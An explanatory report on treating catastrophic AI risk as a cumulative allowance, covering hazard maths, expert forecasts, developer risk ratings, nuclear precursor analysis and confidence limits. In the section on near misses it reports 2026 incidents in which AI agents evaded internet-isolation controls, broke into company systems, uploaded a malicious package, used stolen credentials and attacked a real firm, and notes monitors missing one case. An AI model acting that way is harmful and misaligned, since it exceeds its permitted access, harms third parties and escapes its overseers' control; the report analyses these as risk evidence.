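# Spending a catastrophic AI risk allowance cautiously when the remainder is unknown

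## What is a catastrophic risk allowance, and which parts of it are unknown?

A catastrophic risk allowance is the total probability of AI catastrophe that a society or regulator accepts over a stated period. It resembles a carbon budget, which is the total amount of carbon dioxide that countries can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. Whoever sets the allowance decides how large a total chance of disaster the benefits of advanced AI justify, and treats that total as a stock that AI development gradually uses up. Economists have long studied how fast to use a finite stock, such as an oil field, including cases where nobody knows how much is left. A risk allowance raises the same problem, but is harder to manage because nobody can measure how fast it is being used up.

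The number means little without a definition of catastrophe, and AI companies differ on what counts as one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing severe risks, reserves the term for the worst harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. An allowance of 1 percent would be generous for the collapse of civilisation but might be impossible to meet for an accident that kills 51 people. This report uses catastrophe in the graver sense.

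### Treating risk as a stock

Hazard is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year that lasts ten years adds up to H = 0.01. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in those ten years is

P = 1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.995 percent.

The result is slightly less than 1 percent because the tenth year's hazard matters only if the first nine years have passed safely. The difference is negligible when hazards are this small, so they can simply be added. For large hazards, addition overstates the probability. For example, H = 1 gives a probability of 63 percent, where addition would give 100 percent.

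Activity is the AI development or use that brings benefits and spends the allowance. The hazard at any moment is the amount of activity multiplied by the hazard per unit of activity, which is how much of the allowance one unit uses up. If the hazard per unit stays constant, an allowance permits a fixed total amount of activity. For example, if a year of AI development at the present pace spends 0.05 percentage points, an allowance of 1 percent lasts twenty years at that pace or ten years at double the pace. Either way, spending some of the allowance on a minor product now leaves less for a major medical advance later.

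The comparison with oil is imperfect because a society that exhausts a 1 percent risk allowance will most likely notice nothing and can keep spending, whereas a company that pumps a field dry finds out when the oil stops.

An early proposal to ration the risk of human extinction in this way appeared on an online forum around 2016. Its author suggested tradable "risk contracts", modelled on carbon permits. Anyone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world could do so after buying enough permitted risk from others. A seller would have to reduce the amount of risk transferred to allow for the chance that the buyer broke the terms, so an unreliable buyer would get less for the same money. The author suggested an initial permit of 10⁻¹⁵ for each person alive. For the world population at the time, this totals about 0.0007 percent, less than a thousandth of a 1 percent allowance.

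Other forum members objected that carbon dioxide is easy to measure, but nobody can measure such small probabilities of world destruction, especially when they depend on how adversaries respond to each other. The author replied that an upper bound is enough, as when rocket engineers calculate failure rates for components to decide how many backups to install. A critic answered that such a bound holds only within the model that produced it, and cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models showed little risk. For AI, the critic seems to have the stronger argument. Engineers can test a rocket component many times, while the AI failures that matter most may be ones nobody has thought of. With a larger allowance, a planner need not distinguish one trillionth from two trillionths, but must still distinguish a quarter of a percent from three quarters of a percent.

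Another objection on the forum was that the budget refills after each risk survived, because the survivor has lost nothing. On this argument, a player who survives one round of Russian roulette again has a whole future to gamble with. The objection is right about probability, since risks already survived do not add to the chance of dying tomorrow. But it does not follow that a society should renew its allowance each time it survives. A society that accepted a new 1 percent risk every year would run a total risk of about 39 percent over fifty years, which may be far more than it would have agreed to at the outset. The allowance is a stock only because the society commits itself to a total, counted from a fixed starting date. People who think each decision should be judged by its own advantages and disadvantages will see no reason to make that commitment.

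### What is unknown

In a hypothetical case used in later calculations, a society has accepted a total allowance of 1 percent. It has already taken a risk of either 0.25 or 0.75 percent, with equal probability. The remainder, meaning the allowance minus the risk already taken, is therefore either 0.75 or 0.25 percent, with a mean of 0.5 percent.

At 0.05 percentage points a year, the remainder will last either fifteen years or five. A planner who treats the mean as the true value will plan for ten. If the society had already spent 0.75 percent, it will exceed its limit after the fifth year and end with a total risk of 1.25 percent. If it had spent only 0.25 percent, it will end at 0.75 percent and will have forgone five years of activity whose risk it was willing to accept. A large part of the problem is deciding how to weigh the overshoot against the forgone benefits.

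In this case, only the risk already taken is uncertain. The amount is fixed, but nobody recorded it, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about its size. A society that had taken a 0.25 percent risk would have come through unharmed 99.75 percent of the time, compared with 99.25 percent for one that had taken a 0.75 percent risk. Expert estimates of the danger from AI might make up for the missing record, but they differ widely.

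The current hazard per unit of activity is also unknown, and developers judge it mostly in words rather than numbers. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would publish regular risk reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its main claims about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in words. It describes expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe misalignment that pervades a model unnoticed as "very unlikely". The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had access to non-public data, examined the report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's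 early warning threshold.

The verbal ratings also change. SC Media reported in *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) that, after several security incidents, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". These judgements may well be sound, but a planner cannot subtract "low" from 1 percent. The mean remainder in the example lasts fifty years if "low" means 0.01 percent a year, but only one year if it means 0.5 percent.

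The future hazard is even harder to estimate, because it depends on systems that do not yet exist and decisions not yet made. More capable models could make each unit of activity more dangerous, and better safeguards could make it less so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to a throw of dice, in which the probability of disaster would be fixed. If he is right, the risk of a given piece of AI work can fall while society waits, which is a reason for patience that the owner of a known oil field does not have. But waiting does not lower every kind of hazard.

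State hazard is danger that builds up with time spent at a capability level. For example, each month that a model that could help someone build a biological weapon stays in use is another opportunity for misuse. Slower progress means more time at that level, so it can use up more of the allowance.

Step hazard is the danger that each advance in capability adds, such as the chance that a newly trained model escapes its developers' control. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more years, which reduces their total danger only if people use the extra time to make each step safer.

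### Whether anyone has set such a limit

The 1 percent allowance is a hypothetical figure used for calculation. No government or company is known to have adopted one, and most companies that build advanced AI have not stated in numbers how much risk they would accept.

By late 2025 twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had published safety frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. A December 2025 assessment scored them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Meta (22 percent), OpenAI (16 percent) and xAI (13 percent) scored above 10 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Some companies specified how large a harm they meant. OpenAI's threshold was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI's was more than one hundred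 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No company paired a severity of harm with a probability it would accept, and none documented how it had arrived at its tolerance.

No company, law or standard appears to have set a cumulative limit since then. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026 as current. In it, the company commits to analysing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards for each type of threat, and to explaining whether the benefits justify that risk. The main text sets no numerical ceiling. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. These reports could provide a running account of the allowance, but their required contents do not include the total risk taken to date.

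OpenAI's language is a little closer to that of an allowance. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for several kinds of risk, and does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It also applies safety margins. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had. But its rules for accepting risk are based on tiers of capability, such as whether a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, and do not specify what probability of harm is acceptable.

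When companies do publish numbers, these can measure something other than the chance of catastrophe. According to *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI aimed to have its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to keep their rate of dishonesty on a test named MASK below 1 in 2. Both figures describe how a model behaves in tests. Converting them into a chance of catastrophe would require further estimates, such as how many people try to misuse the model and how many of those would succeed. The institute's next review found that the frameworks of leading companies still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

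The law has largely followed company practice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, and could do so without stating a total probability of catastrophe.

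Older industries set numerical limits, but as rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that prevent safe flight and landing, and a British nuclear limit of one in ten thousand per plant-year for the risk of death. A rate limits how fast an allowance is spent, but not the total. A plant that ran at the British limit for forty years would accumulate a 0.4 percent risk of death. A proposed cap of 1 percent a month on the danger from AI is also a rate, and would let the whole allowance in the example be spent in about a month.

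Ziosi and colleagues also note that many AI developers assess marginal risk, the danger a new model adds compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. Each addition can look small while the baseline keeps rising, so absolute risk can grow across the industry undetected. An allowance would instead count every addition against the same total.

The lack of numbers has a practical reason. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a GovAI research summary, describes limits on risk as more principled than limits on capability, but harder to evaluate reliably. It recommends that companies define acceptable risk, use that definition to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. It describes regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. That seems right especially for a cumulative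 allowance, because the total depends on all developers and no single company can keep within it alone. Anthropic gives a similar reason for dropping its earlier commitment to hold its own models to an acceptable level of risk whatever its rivals did. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had likewise weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own when they approached a danger limit.

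## How well can the risk already taken and the current hazard be known?

People who have studied the danger from AI disagree about its size by a factor of more than a hundred. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views and asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), gave 0.12 percent. Both groups answered the same question, so differing definitions do not explain the gap. But the institute looked for people who disagreed, and two experts picked at random would probably be closer together.

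### What forecasters expect

Estimates differ less between larger groups. In the institute's 2022 tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 12 percent among AI specialists and 2.13 percent among superforecasters, according to a summary by Hadshar and the institute.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts a similar question. Their answers, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend heavily on how fast AI advances. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 1, 5 and 10 percent. The median estimate for 2030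 is therefore about twelve times higher in the second scenario than in the first, and that gap doesn't include disagreement between experts.

AI researchers as a profession are also worried. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, the median chance given for human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent, or 10 percent on one version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Some versions set no end date, so answers to those cover all future AI. In a February 2026 survey of people due to attend a summit on existential risk, 59 respondents gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Individual answers ran from 5 to 95 percent. This sample probably underrepresents people who think the risk is negligible, since they would have had little reason to attend.

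Estimates are much higher when the definition of catastrophe includes less severe outcomes. The 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes another study, from June 2026, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition included losses above $100 billion and large-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Because both results cover these less severe outcomes, neither can be used directly to set an allowance for the worst ones.

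Estimates for a single decade are rarer. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The table converts this and other forecasts into an average yearly hazard and shows how long the example's mean remainder of 0.5 percent would last at that rate. The conversions are illustrative and do not come from the forecasters.

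| Forecast | Event and period | Probability | Average hazard per year | A 0.5 percent remainder lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, Forecasting Research Institute | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.0016% | about 300 years |
| 2026 panel, slow progress, Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die, by 2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% | about 28 years |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress, Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die, by 2030 | 1% | 0.2% | about 2 years |
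| Concerned group, Forecasting Research Institute | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.3% | under 2 years |
| Hubinger, in Axios | Extinction within a decade | over 10% | over 1% | under 6 months |

Spreading each forecast evenly over its years is crude. For example, the panel's figures for rapid progress imply a risk of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. The forecasts also concern different events. Even so, a planner who took these forecasters seriously could not tell whether the remainder would last for months or for centuries.

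Averaging the opinions does not resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, and the sceptics' figure barely affects it. The geometric mean is about 1.5 percent, which is roughly 13 times the lower figure and one-thirteenth of the higher one.

Past accuracy does not show who is right either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. People also may not have stable beliefs about very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey, respondents who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. The median for answers given as odds of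 one in some number was about 750,000 times lower.

### What developers say about current models

Most of the danger in these forecasts comes from systems that nobody has built yet. The hazard today depends on the models in use now, including those that companies keep for internal work, and the developers know these best. Anthropic has rated the danger from misalignment in its own models four times in ten months:

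- October 2025: Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from models deployed that summer "very low, but not fully negligible".
- February 2026: Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6.
- April 2026: Anthropic still rated the risk very low, but higher than before.
- August 2026: the company raised its rating to "low".

The ratings show the direction in which risk is changing but not its size, and outside reviewers have not always accepted them. METR (2026) examined the company's February report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The reviewers concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim and criticised the rigour of its overall argument.

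In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should publish probabilities anyway, including one for dangers they haven't thought of, and revise them as they learn. Even a guess would let a planner subtract the risk already taken from the allowance, and others could criticize it. But informed estimates differ by a factor of 170, so the number might depend more on who chose it than on the model.

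Ratings of past risk can change too. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic revised an earlier risk rating for the worse after discovering the gap. No disaster is known to have followed, but the company had taken a risk for eleven months without counting it. A running total of past risk would need to allow for such corrections.

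### What survival teaches

Each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the hazard is low, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much. Suppose a planner's beliefs about the yearly hazard follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for an unknown rate, with shape 1 and rate 100 years. The mean is the shape divided by the rate, or 1 percent a year. The distribution is broad, with a 5 percent chance that the hazard is above 3 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that it is below 0.1 percent.

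If the hazard is λ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying the planner's initial beliefs by this chance gives a new gamma distribution with the same shape and a rate of 100 + t years. The new mean hazard is

1 / (100 + t).

After four safe years it is 1/104, or 0.96 percent. Four years of survival have reduced the estimate by about a twenty-fifth.

Establishing a low hazard this way takes thousands of years. After t safe years, the probability that the hazard exceeds 0.1 percent a year is e^(−0.001(100 + t)). This falls to 5 percent when 100 + t reaches about 2,996, so the planner needs roughly 2,900 safe years to be 95 percent confident that the hazard is no higher than that. Someone who ignores prior beliefs, and rules out only hazards that would have left less than a 5 percent chance of survival, needs the full 2,996. By that standard, four safe years rule out only hazards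 above 0.75 a year, which would mean a better-than-even chance of catastrophe every year.

Survival is even weaker evidence of how much risk society has already taken. In the example, the absence of a catastrophe raises the probability that society has taken the lower risk, 0.25 percent, from 50 to 50.13 percent. The mean remainder rises from 0.5 to 0.5006 percent.

Both calculations overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat every year as a test of equally capable models. Most of the safe years so far involved weaker models than those now in use. A planner could allow for this by counting each past year as, say, a quarter of a year of experience with current models. The mean hazard would then fall only to 0.99 percent. How much to discount is a judgement about whether danger grows smoothly with capability or appears suddenly. Anthropic partly assumes smooth growth when it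 argues, in its August risk report, that severe misalignment throughout its newest models is unlikely. Part of its reasoning is that staff found none in earlier models trained in similar ways. That inference also requires that staff would have noticed such misalignment if it had been present.

Some scholars doubt that survival can be taken at face value at all. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom point out that nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. The historical record therefore comes only from histories that left observers, and it understates how often the worst events occur. In a simple version of their model, a disaster strikes with probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among the histories with survivors, the share that contain the disaster is

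PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If a disaster has a 50 percent chance of striking (P) and there is a 10 percent chance that anyone survives it (Q), only about 9 percent of surviving histories will contain the disaster. If nobody can survive it, no surviving history will contain it, however likely it was.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this creates no bias for people who reason from all their evidence, including the fact that they exist. In a well-known thought experiment that supports him, a prisoner survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed the alternative, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Likewise, survival is more probable if the hazard is low, so it is evidence of a low hazard. Thomas's reply seems right, because the chance of surviving a given hazard is well defined whether or not anyone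 would be left to notice a failure. For AI, the question makes little difference to the estimate, since the mean hazard in the example is 1 percent if survival is ignored and 0.96 percent if it counts in full.

### Near misses in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators had the same difficulty, because reactor meltdowns are too rare to estimate risk from alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore also counts events that could have led to one. In 1978 an expert committee recommended using operating experience more to assess risk. The commission set up its accident sequence precursor programme in summer 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim was to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants over a given period. A cumulative AI allowance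 would need the same kind of estimate.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Plant operators must report certain failures, and a contractor screens the reports and discards about 85 percent. For the rest, analysts may take a computer model of that specific plant, mark whatever failed as failed, and calculate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too. If the event was a sudden disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the probability of core damage (damage to the reactor's fuel) given that disturbance. If a safety component was out of order for a while, the result is the extra probability of core damage over that time. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least about one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

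In February 1996, for example, a transformer shorted out during a storm at the Catawba plant in South Carolina and cut off the plant's outside power. An emergency generator started, but the breaker that should have connected it stayed open until operators closed it 2 hours and 25 minutes later. Nobody was harmed, but the analysts put the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

A few events account for most of the estimated risk. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005. The probability of core damage exceeded one in a million for 262 of them, one in a thousand for 26 and one in ten for three. Taking the lowest value in each band gives a total of at least 0.36 expected core-damage accidents over 37 years, of which the three worst events contribute 0.3. (This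 total is a rough calculation, not a figure the organisation published.) NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors in ten years, two of which account for about 65 percent of the total risk. Counting every incident equally would therefore be a poor way to estimate how much risk an industry had taken.

Gaps in the models also limit the method. Analysts did not include earthquakes for all degraded conditions until 2018, and most plant models still leave out internal fires and floods, which analysts assess separately and more roughly. One of the three worst events in the record was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

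### Counting near misses with AI agents

The closest AI equivalents so far are the 2026 cases in which AI agents left their test environments. In July, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". In late May, one of the company's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant what the team had seen was, and the alert that led to the discovery came only on 19 July.

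Anthropic found four incidents of its own. In each, the company had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Another model attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's.

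Some of the information needed to assign these incidents a conditional probability of catastrophe, as the nuclear analysts do, already exists. Anthropic reran one model from points partway through its attack. In the original incident the model had stopped once it identified its targets as real, but in most of the reruns it carried on. The harmless ending may therefore have been luck, which is what a precursor analysis is meant to measure. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic also tested its safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters it uses in its coding product would have blocked two of them. New monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's claim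 to be in a simulation as true.

Nobody has a probability for the last step, from an attack to a global disaster. Suppose, as a crude illustration, that a model persists 80 percent of the time and the safeguards miss one attack in three. The chance that an attack goes ahead is then about 27 percent. The probability of catastrophe is this figure multiplied by the chance that such an attack grows into a global disaster. If that chance is one in a million, the incident used up a negligible part of the allowance. If it is one in a thousand, the incident used up 0.027 percentage points, and four such incidents would have used up about a fifth of the mean remainder. Nuclear analysts can estimate the corresponding step because they know the physical path to core damage and have failure records for pumps and generators. Nobody has a comparable model of how a break-in by AI agents would lead to the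 collapse of civilisation, and the two breaches show only the beginning of one possible path.

An AI count would also need a reliable search for incidents and an agreed measure of exposure. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe. The first search implies about one harmful run in 24,000, which is more informative about tests with an open connection. The second implies about one in 69 million, which is more informative about the company's activity as a whole. Without a rule for choosing between these rates, a developer could report either.

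Even a good precursor count would measure past risk better than current hazard, because companies fix the problems they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened their isolation and monitoring since the incidents. Some experts on the 2026 forecasting panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale could happen. If they are right, a year with many near misses should lower the estimate of the remaining allowance, but need not raise the forecast of the next year's risk by as much.

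Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that would track the risk of an AI system in use. It would observe only what the AI receives and does, predict the next interaction, and treat surprises as evidence about hidden risk in the AI's training data, hardware or model. Each of these three components has a risk budget, and the system aims to keep all three within budget over a set number of future steps, with a stated probability. When the estimated risk gets too high, it can restrict the data, computing power or model that the AI uses. The system would learn from a database of past behaviour whose causes have been established, for example by controlled experiments or incident investigations, so precursor reports would be suitable data for it.

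A catastrophe allowance limits total risk, but this design's budget, like the aviation and nuclear limits, caps only the risk at each moment. An operator could track the total by adding up the estimates over time. Calibration is harder, and Banerjee and Raju note that someone must still define the scale of harm and set the budgets. A database of past behaviour can show how often an AI system leaks data, but it contains no catastrophes from which to learn the warning signs.

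### Harm that is already under way

A step taken last year may already have made a catastrophe inevitable without any visible effect yet, so surviving until now doesn't show that the danger is past. For example, a model might have left a hidden weakness in code that later systems depend on, or tampered with the data used to train later models. Anthropic's August risk report considers both of these routes to disaster, among others.

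The economists Matti Liski and François Salanié study this kind of danger in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2020). In their model, a planner raises a stock, such as the carbon in the atmosphere, to levels that nobody has tried before. Each new level may trigger a catastrophe that arrives only after a delay of unknown length. Reaching a level unharmed would prove it safe if catastrophes were immediate, but because of the delay, past increases may already have triggered one that has yet to occur. The planner has to estimate this risk from the history of the stock and from beliefs about the length of the delay.

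A simple calculation in the same spirit, though not from their paper, shows how much a delay weakens the evidence from survival. Suppose AI development triggers catastrophes at a constant but unknown rate, and each appears after an exponentially distributed delay averaging ten years. Four years without a catastrophe then provide only as much information as 0.7 years would without a delay. The planner who began with a mean hazard estimate of 1 percent a year would lower it to 0.993 percent, compared with 0.96 percent if harm were immediate.

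The delay before harm appears also changes what a halt can achieve. If a society adds 0.05 percentage points of risk a year for ten years, it takes a total risk of 0.5 percent. With an average delay of ten years, about 0.32 percentage points of that are still pending at the end. If the society then stopped all AI development, it would still face a hazard of about 0.03 percent a year, which would fade over the following decades, or sooner if someone found and repaired the damage. With an average delay of one year, only 0.05 percentage points would be pending and most of the danger would pass within two years, so waiting is more informative when harm appears quickly.

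Society should therefore count a risk against the allowance when someone takes the step, not when the harm would appear. Otherwise a developer could take many dangerous steps in a short time and report after each that nothing had happened.

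## Why should doubt about a probability change how fast it is spent?

There is a simple argument that it should not. Suppose a project carries a risk of catastrophe of either 0.25 or 0.75 percent, with equal probability. The chance that it ends in catastrophe is 0.5 percent, exactly as if everyone knew the risk to be 0.5 percent. Expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, gives both projects the same value. If the future is worth U without a catastrophe and U − L with one, a project with risk p is worth

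U − pL.

This is linear in p, so the planner needs only the average of p. Writing about climate change, the economists Heal and Millner (2015) point out that traditional theory requires planners to merge rival models' predictions into one distribution, even if they have no confidence that they can tell which model is best.

### When doubt loosens the limit

Over long periods, doubt can even permit more activity. A known hazard of 1 percent a year gives a 39 percent chance of catastrophe over 50 years. If the hazard is instead 0.1 or 1.9 percent a year, with equal probability, the average hazard is the same but the chance of catastrophe is

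1 − ½(e^(−0.05) + e^(−0.95)) ≈ 33 percent.

The chance of catastrophe is lower under the uncertain hazard than under the known one because a high hazard would probably cause the catastrophe early, so later years could add little risk. Fifty safe years would also raise the probability that the hazard is the lower one from 50 to 71 percent. A society willing to accept a 39 percent risk could continue for about 67 years under the uncertain hazard, compared with 50 under the known one.

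The same mathematics appears in research on how people value delayed rewards. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that someone unsure how quickly a promised reward might be lost should weight each possible rate of loss by its probability. For some beliefs, the chance that the reward survives to time t is then 1/(1 + kt), which eventually falls much more slowly than an exponential. The gamma distribution used earlier to show what we learn from surviving gives this curve with k = 0.01, and the same 33 percent chance of catastrophe over 50 years as before.

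With an allowance of 1 percent, this effect almost vanishes. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.095 percent a year for ten years. The total risk is 0.498 percent, compared with 0.499 percent for a known hazard of 0.05 percent a year. A planner who cares only about the average therefore has no reason to speed up or slow down.

### A limit on the planner's own belief

Whether this argument settles the matter depends on what the allowance limits, and a number alone doesn't specify that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends stating risk tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability. Even a developer that did this could mean either its best estimate of the probability or a figure it is confident the real probability does not exceed.

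If the allowance limits the planner's own degree of belief, the argument from averages is correct. In the running example, the planner may spend the whole mean remainder of 0.5 percent. The true total may then exceed 1 percent, but the planner has still kept to the limit as defined, because the possible overshoot and underspending cancel out.

Some proposals for managing AI risk work partly this way. Banerjee and Raju would count continually updated Bayesian estimates against each component's risk budget. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that accepts risk scores up to 0.25 and approves a system because its estimated score is 0.18. The organisation would approve the system whether the score could plausibly be 0.17 to 0.19 or 0.02 to 0.6.

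Doubt can still slow such a planner by changing the average. People often express doubt as a best guess with a margin of error, such as "0.05 percent a year, but perhaps ten times more". The hazard can be ten times higher than the guess but cannot fall below zero, so the high values raise the average above the guess. A planner who budgets with the best guess will spend too fast, even if only average risk matters.

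### A limit on the true chance

Society might instead want to be confident that the true chance of catastrophe stays below 1 percent. For a reactor, the true chance is roughly the rate at which many similar reactors would fail over a long time. An AI catastrophe of the gravest kind can happen only once, so the nearest equivalent is the probability someone would assign if they knew how the models and safeguards worked. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) predicts that people will continue to lack this knowledge under current methods of AI development, partly because there is little historical data and researchers can learn only a limited amount from studying models' internal workings.

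Let R be the remainder, h the hazard per unit of activity and A the amount of future activity. A confidence limit of 95 percent requires

Pr(hA ≤ R) ≥ 0.95.

If R is known, the most activity the planner may allow is

A = R / h₉₅,

where h₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the hazard, the value that it has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. Suppose the planner's beliefs about the hazard are lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If m is the median and σ the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

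h₉₅ = m·e^(1.645σ), and the mean is m·e^(σ²/2).

If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, σ is about 1.4 and the mean is 2.66 times the median. The confidence limit then allows a tenth as much activity as the median would, and about 27 percent as much as the mean would. The table applies these formulas to a known remainder of 0.5 percent and a median hazard of 0.05 percentage points a year. Its figures are illustrative calculations, not taken from a published source.

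| Value the planner uses | Hazard, percentage points a year | Activity permitted at the present pace |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.05 | 10 years |
| Mean | 0.13 | 3.75 years |
| 90 percent confidence | 0.30 | 1.7 years |
| 95 percent confidence | 0.50 | 1 year |
| 99 percent confidence | 1.30 | under 5 months |

The choice between 90 and 99 percent confidence changes the permitted activity by a factor of more than four, and people can't settle that choice by calculation. If a society set its allowance at 1 percent after long debate but let its engineers choose the confidence level, the engineers would be making much of the decision about how much activity to permit.

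Doubt about the remainder tightens the limit further. If the remainder is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75 percent, independently of the hazard, a planner who requires 95 percent confidence can allow about nine months of activity. Combining the lower remainder with the 95th percentile of the hazard would allow only six months. This gives about 97 percent confidence, more than the rule requires, because the remainder and the hazard are seldom both so unfavourable.

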